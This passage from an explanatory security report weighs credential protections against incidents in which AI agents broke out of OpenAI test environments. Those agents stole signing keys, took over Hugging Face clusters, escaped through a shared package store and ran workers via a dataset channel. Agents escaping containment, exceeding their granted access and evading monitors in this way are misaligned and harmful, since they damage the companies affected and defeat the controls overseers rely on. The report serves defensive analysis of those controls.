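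A stolen signing key takes away even this benefit, because the thief can create new tokens from anywhere. The company's systems have no record of issuing these tokens, so staff can't find them by checking that record. OpenAI found that agents in its own network that could create new administrator tokens didn't need to leave a hidden program behind to get back in.

Encrypting the stored signing key wouldn't have protected it at Hugging Face, because the system decrypts a key for any reader with permission, and the agents had permission. A company can instead keep the signing key in a separate service that signs tokens but never releases the key. This prevents theft of the key but not misuse, as trackr.live notes, because an intruder who controls a program with access to the service can have it sign any token. The company therefore also needs a check that blocks requests to sign tokens the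 program doesn't need for its normal work.

Replacing a stolen signing key may not take effect immediately either. Services often keep their own copy of the list of keys they trust, and each can keep accepting forged tokens until it updates that copy.

### Narrow scopes

Narrow permissions still restrict an intruder who renews a credential, since the new one has the same limits as the old one. In July, narrow permissions restricted the GPT-5.6 agent, which got little from its temporary credentials.

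OpenAI's table of events records a similar case in the company's own package store. On 9 July, agents obtained tokens that lasted a year but carried only the rights of an anonymous visitor. They then tried to become administrators, but failed until they stole a signing key four days later. The one-year tokens were less useful to them than a 24-hour token with many rights.

In Entro's test with planted AWS keys, narrow permissions blocked every attempt to call a model. This is some direct evidence that limiting a key's permissions can stop someone who steals it from using it to call models.

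Broad permissions allowed much of the damage at Hugging Face. Software that attaches storage to the company's machines had permission to create containers anywhere in the company's cluster. According to trackr.live, the agents used this permission to take full control of one machine and then spread to eleven machines.

The connector credential that gave access to several clusters had an even broader scope. It belonged to an administrators' group whose unrestricted access is built into the cluster software, so an owner can't reduce members' access even by removing every rule that mentions the group. A checklist from the Center for Internet Security, which Trend Micro reproduces, advises against using this group unless strictly necessary. Hugging Face says it has since introduced stricter controls on what its clusters will run.

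A key that grants only the access its job requires can still do harm. The agents' key to Hugging Face's source code could change files, presumably because some automated tool needed to. A separate rule about which changes could run limited the damage. trackr.live counts this rule among the few controls that held, since it stopped malicious edits to the scripts that build the company's software. But OpenAI later reported that the agents' proposed change had still triggered an automated job, which sent a signal over the network.

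The more common problem is that people don't use narrow scopes. Choosing permissions takes time, and a developer who picks too few gets errors. Better defaults can help. Hugging Face said in 2024 that fine-grained tokens would become its default, according to ITPro. In 2026, Google began limiting new keys from AI Studio to Gemini. But a default affects only new keys, so old broad keys remain until someone replaces them.

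### Separate keys for separate jobs

If every program has its own key, someone who steals one gets only that program's access. The owner can also cancel that key without breaking other programs, which removes much of the fear of outages that leads owners to leave leaked keys active.

METR keeps its keys for publicly available models separate from its more sensitive keys for unreleased models, which limited the damage from the March theft. The researcher whose machine the attacker entered had no access to the sensitive keys, so the stolen key worked only for models that anyone could pay to use.

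Separate keys also make it easier to work out who did what. When Hugging Face removed its shared organisation tokens in 2024, it listed "increased traceability and audit capabilities" among the benefits, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*. If ten people share a token, a log entry can't show which of them used it or whether a thief did.

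The same reasoning applies to AI agents. Kennedy (2026), in *Agentic containment escapes*, argues that companies should treat agents as "sophisticated nonhuman identities with distinct permissions and credentials". For example, a developer would give a coding agent its own GitHub token for one repository instead of sharing their own. This is an industry analyst's judgement, not a research finding, but it fits the July record, in which a login shared by many test runs helped agents take over OpenAI's package store. Removing that login blocked only one route, and the agents soon got out through a different flaw.

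Using separate keys does little to limit the damage from a leak if they are all stored in the same place, like the six in the sewing-machine developer's .env file or the 136 in one stored object at Hugging Face. More keys are also harder to track, and GitGuardian says software identities already outnumber employees by 109 to one.

### Restricting where a key works

Some services let owners list the network addresses that a key will work from. A thief who copies the key from a public repository then gets an error when trying to use it from any other address.

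Accepting cloud credentials only from their owner's network would probably have made the May 2026 attack on a Marimo notebook harder. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes how the intruder took two cloud credentials from the victim's machine and used them through 11 addresses belonging to Cloudflare's computing service. The restriction would have blocked those requests, but the intruder could already run commands on the victim's machine and might have used the credentials from there.

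Hugging Face restricted access to its source code in this way, so the agents needed the VPN key as well as the code key. According to OpenAI, the agents found the code key at 19:32 on 11 July and had the VPN key 46 minutes later. They downloaded the code more than a day after that, but the restriction didn't cause the delay, since they already had both keys.

Restricting the network a key can be used from is only as effective as the control over who can join that network, and at Hugging Face one reusable key was enough to join.

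Restricting a key to approved network addresses also works poorly with serverless computing. The provider runs a customer's code on whichever machine is free, so the address the code connects from may change from one run to the next. If the owner allows all of the provider's addresses, any thief who rents a machine there could use the key too.

### Spending limits

A spending limit stops a key, a project or a whole account from spending more than a set amount, whereas a spending alert only sends a message and depends on somebody reading it.

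The thief behind the small Mexican company's $82,000 Gemini bill was running up about $1,700 an hour in charges. A monthly spending limit of $500, well above the company's normal spending, would have stopped the thief in under 20 minutes if the provider had counted the usage without delay.

Published incidents show what happens when a key has no limit, but none is a good example of a limit stopping a theft. METR couldn't set a limit on its stolen key, and it now monitors its keys for unusual use. A limit would have helped METR less than it would have helped the Mexican company, because METR runs very large tests and would have had to set the limit high.

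When a stolen key reaches its spending limit, the owner's programs may stop too. A thief could use up a shop's monthly budget overnight and leave its chatbot out of service until someone raised the limit. Using separate keys with separate budgets reduces this risk.

Agents could also get around low limits by collecting more keys. A $50 limit protects one owner well, but a thief with 200 such keys can still spend $10,000. And a spending limit doesn't protect private files or other credentials, since reading them may cost almost nothing.

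### Limits on outbound traffic

A company can block the machines that run its agents from contacting anything outside an approved list. An agent that finds a leaked key then can't reach the service where the key works. The block also makes it harder for malicious code to send out keys it finds.

OpenAI had such outbound controls in July, and they blocked direct attempts to reach the internet. On 9 July they stopped an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its test environment. The agent then got out through Artifactory, the package store, which had its own connection.

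After OpenAI rebuilt the store on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, but one at 00:06 on 8 July succeeded. Blocking a machine's own outside connection isn't enough if the machine can reach another that has one.

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Horatau (2026) calls this an ordinary design failure. The agents were isolated from one another, but they could all reach one shared component with network access. OpenAI's changes since then address that problem. It removed Artifactory from this research environment and put two independent layers of network control around high-risk runs. It is also preventing those runs from changing their own network rules. OpenAI hasn't published a test of the new arrangement against agents as capable as the ones that escaped.

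A strict list of approved sites can still leave a way out if users can post to those sites. At Hugging Face, the agents controlled the company's workers by leaving instructions in a Hugging Face dataset and collecting the results there. The workers' job is to read datasets from the site, so blocking all access to it would have stopped them from doing that job.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential can reveal a thief, though it doesn't stop the theft. The owner plants a fake key where no legitimate program would use it, and any attempt to use the key raises an alarm. This is useful because theft with a real key is hard to spot. GitGuardian cites a 2025 IBM report in which breaches that began with stolen credentials took up to 186 days to identify.

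In the tests with planted AWS keys, strangers did use the decoys, but automated scanners set off many of the alarms when the decoys were in public. A decoy inside a private network should produce fewer alarms, and each is more likely to mean that somebody has broken in.

Decoys may work especially well against agents. Rob T. Lee, formerly chief of research at SANS, a security training organisation, writes that agents can't easily tell valid credentials from planted ones, and recommends using decoys "liberally". Lee discloses that he helped write the post-mortem that makes this recommendation. An agent that tries every key it finds would probably set off a decoy sooner than a careful person would, but neither Lee's article nor the published accounts of the July intrusion describe this happening.

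An agent might also learn to avoid decoy keys, as the attacker in Unit 42's research probably did, and agents that share notes could warn one another about a suspicious key. Owners can make this harder by varying where they put the decoys and what they look like.

A decoy's alarm is useful only if someone responds to it. At Hugging Face in July, such an alarm might have gone unanswered over the weekend, as the other warning signs did. OpenAI is adding decoys to its research network. It is also adding a system that notifies staff around the clock about the most serious alerts from monitoring its models' reasoning.

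### Do keys matter if agents can find new flaws?

An agent that can find new software flaws might not need leaked keys. If so, a year spent tidying up credentials would do little to protect an organisation from the most capable agents. The July agents found several previously unknown flaws, and by December GPT-6.2 Astra was breaking into AISI's hardened network in every run. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of corporate security chiefs reviewed, lists among its lessons that basic security hygiene alone can't stop autonomous agents.

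The July record supports part of this argument. The agents got from user accounts into Hugging Face's internal systems by exploiting flaws that more careful handling of tokens would not have fixed. A flaw in the program that checks permissions can also make a narrow scope ineffective, as happened in June when agents turned OpenAI's shared Artifactory login into administrator access.

Agents that could find new flaws still used leaked keys whenever they had them. Exposed accounts gave them an early foothold outside OpenAI. GitGuardian, drawing on an update OpenAI published in late July, counts exposed credentials for four accounts at four services. The agents used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. They might have managed without these accounts, but would have had to create their own.

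Keys mattered even more once the agents were inside. A single shared key gave them administrative control of several clusters, and the published accounts describe no new flaw that they used to gain it. The GPT-5.6 agent with narrow credentials exploited the same flaw as the others to get onto a worker, but got almost no further. This comparison isn't controlled, because the agents that went further mostly used a different and more persistent model. Some of them also began with narrow credentials and found ways to get better ones.

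The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on keeping intruders out, but limiting what keys permit still matters. If an agent can always find some way onto a machine, what it does next depends heavily on the credentials there. Horatau makes a similar point about web browsers, whose designers assume that an attacker will eventually break the sandbox and try to make sure the attacker gains little by it.

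Most thieves also don't have an agent of this kind. People who resell stolen model access mainly need working keys, and copying one from a public page takes less effort than finding a new flaw. OpenAI has more reason than most to stress how capable its agents were, but it still calls limited permissions, isolation and strong authentication "as vital as ever".

### How strong is the evidence for each measure?

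The table ranks the measures by the strength of the evidence that they work, strongest first, not by usefulness. A spending limit is at the bottom because none was tested in these incidents, yet it may be a hobbyist's best protection against a huge bill. "Incident record" covers cases where a measure worked and cases where its absence made things worse.

| Measure | Type of evidence | Main support | Compute theft or movement between accounts? |
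|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scopes | Experiment and incident record | Entro's permissions blocked every model call; narrow credentials stopped one agent in July | Both |
| Decoy credentials | Experiment in public places; expert judgement for agents inside a network | Strangers used planted AWS keys within minutes | Both, but only by raising an alarm |
| Separate keys per job | Incident record | METR's stolen key worked only for public models; a shared key opened several Hugging Face clusters | Both |
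| Limits on outbound traffic | Incident record, mixed | OpenAI's controls refused a direct connection, but agents went through a shared service | Both, if the agent is on the owner's machines |
| Restrictions on the calling network | Incident record, mixed | Agents needed a VPN key as well as a code key to copy Hugging Face's source code | Both, unless the thief can join the permitted network |
| Short-lived credentials | Expert judgement; the incident record mainly shows their limits | Old leaked keys often still work, but agents inside Hugging Face could request new tokens | Both, with more effect on compute theft |
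| Spending limits | Expert judgement | METR had no limit on its stolen key and lost about $600,000 worth of credits | Compute theft only |
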